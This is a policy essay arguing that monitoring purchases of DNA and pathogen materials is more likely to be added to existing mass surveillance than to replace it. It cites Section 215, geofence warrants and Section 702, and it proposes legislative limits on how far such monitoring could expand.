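People who call purchase monitoring an alternative to mass surveillance usually mean that it would make mass surveillance unnecessary. The best evidence for this is that targeted methods already did most of what the phone programme was meant to do. After a frightening incident, a government with good checks on DNA and live pathogens could strengthen them, while a government without such checks might find it harder to resist demands to monitor everyone's computers. If the dangerous materials remain specialised, watching their buyers would also produce far fewer false alarms than mass surveillance.

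But a government can adopt purchase monitoring without giving up any of its existing surveillance powers. The PATRIOT Act gave banks new duties to watch their customers and also contained Section 215, which the government then used for the phone programme. The new American policy on DNA orders does not reduce any surveillance power. Supporters of using both methods would say that together they miss fewer people than one alone. A purchase can draw attention to a person, and communications can reveal whether anyone else is involved. Someone who already has the materials, or steals them, might be visible only through communications.

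Purchase monitoring could also grow into mass surveillance, as more goods join the list. If 1% of adults bought each listed product in a given year, and these purchases were independent, the share of adults recorded would be:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of products. Ten products would record about 10% of adults, 69 would record half, and 100 would record 63%. If only one adult in 10,000 bought each product, a list of 100 would record about 1%. The choice of products therefore matters much more than the length of the list. Adding another specialised reagent would affect few people, whereas adding a common household chemical could affect millions.

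Section 215 is the most worrying precedent, because it too was a law about business records. Officials used a secret interpretation of it, rather than a new law, to create a programme covering most of the country, and Congress twice postponed the law's expiry without changing it. Police use of geofence warrants also grew rapidly once the data was available. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

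AI makes it cheaper to expand monitoring. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that authoritarian governments used to need a large and obedient workforce to spy on their citizens. If an analyst took ten minutes to review one person's purchases, reviewing 100 million people once a year would take more than 9,000 analysts. Using AI would cost about $20 million, based on IFP's estimate of $0.20 per customer checked. The essay also warns that governments can "launder" surveillance by buying commercial data. A law that leaves sales records with sellers would give little protection if the police could buy them.

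Leicht expects security controls on AI to develop in a similar way, with officials introducing an excessive measure, partly retreating after protests, and keeping the rest in force. However, expansion is not inevitable. Oregon and Mississippi ended their prescription rules for cold medicine, the United States stopped requiring companies to report their owners, and Congress ended bulk collection of phone records. Governments seem most willing to withdraw a control when it annoys many people and has little visible benefit. A check that affects only a few thousand scientists may annoy too few voters for governments to withdraw it.

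Unless legislators act, it seems most likely that purchase monitoring will be added to mass surveillance rather than replace it. Intelligence agencies have other reasons to keep their powers, and purchase checks would not cover cyberattacks, spying or attacks with ordinary weapons. A more realistic hope is that good purchase checks will remove one argument for new mass surveillance, which is that there is no other way to find people who use AI offline. The risk that purchase monitoring will expand is smaller for DNA, where the list of items worth monitoring is naturally specialised, than for chemicals, computers or general laboratory supplies.

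Legislators could reduce that risk by naming the products in the law, requiring a public vote to add anything that ordinary households buy, and forbidding the use of the records for unrelated offences. They could also forbid agencies to buy the records. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the system, but recent experience with Section 702 shows that it has to be drafted carefully. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection has continued since the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, because the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets the agencies collect until that certification expires. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), supporters want to restore the authority through the annual defence act before a new Democratic majority takes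 office and probably reforms it. A purchase-monitoring law could prevent collection from continuing after it expires by ending every authorisation on the same day as the law itself, and requiring sellers to delete any records they had kept only because of it.
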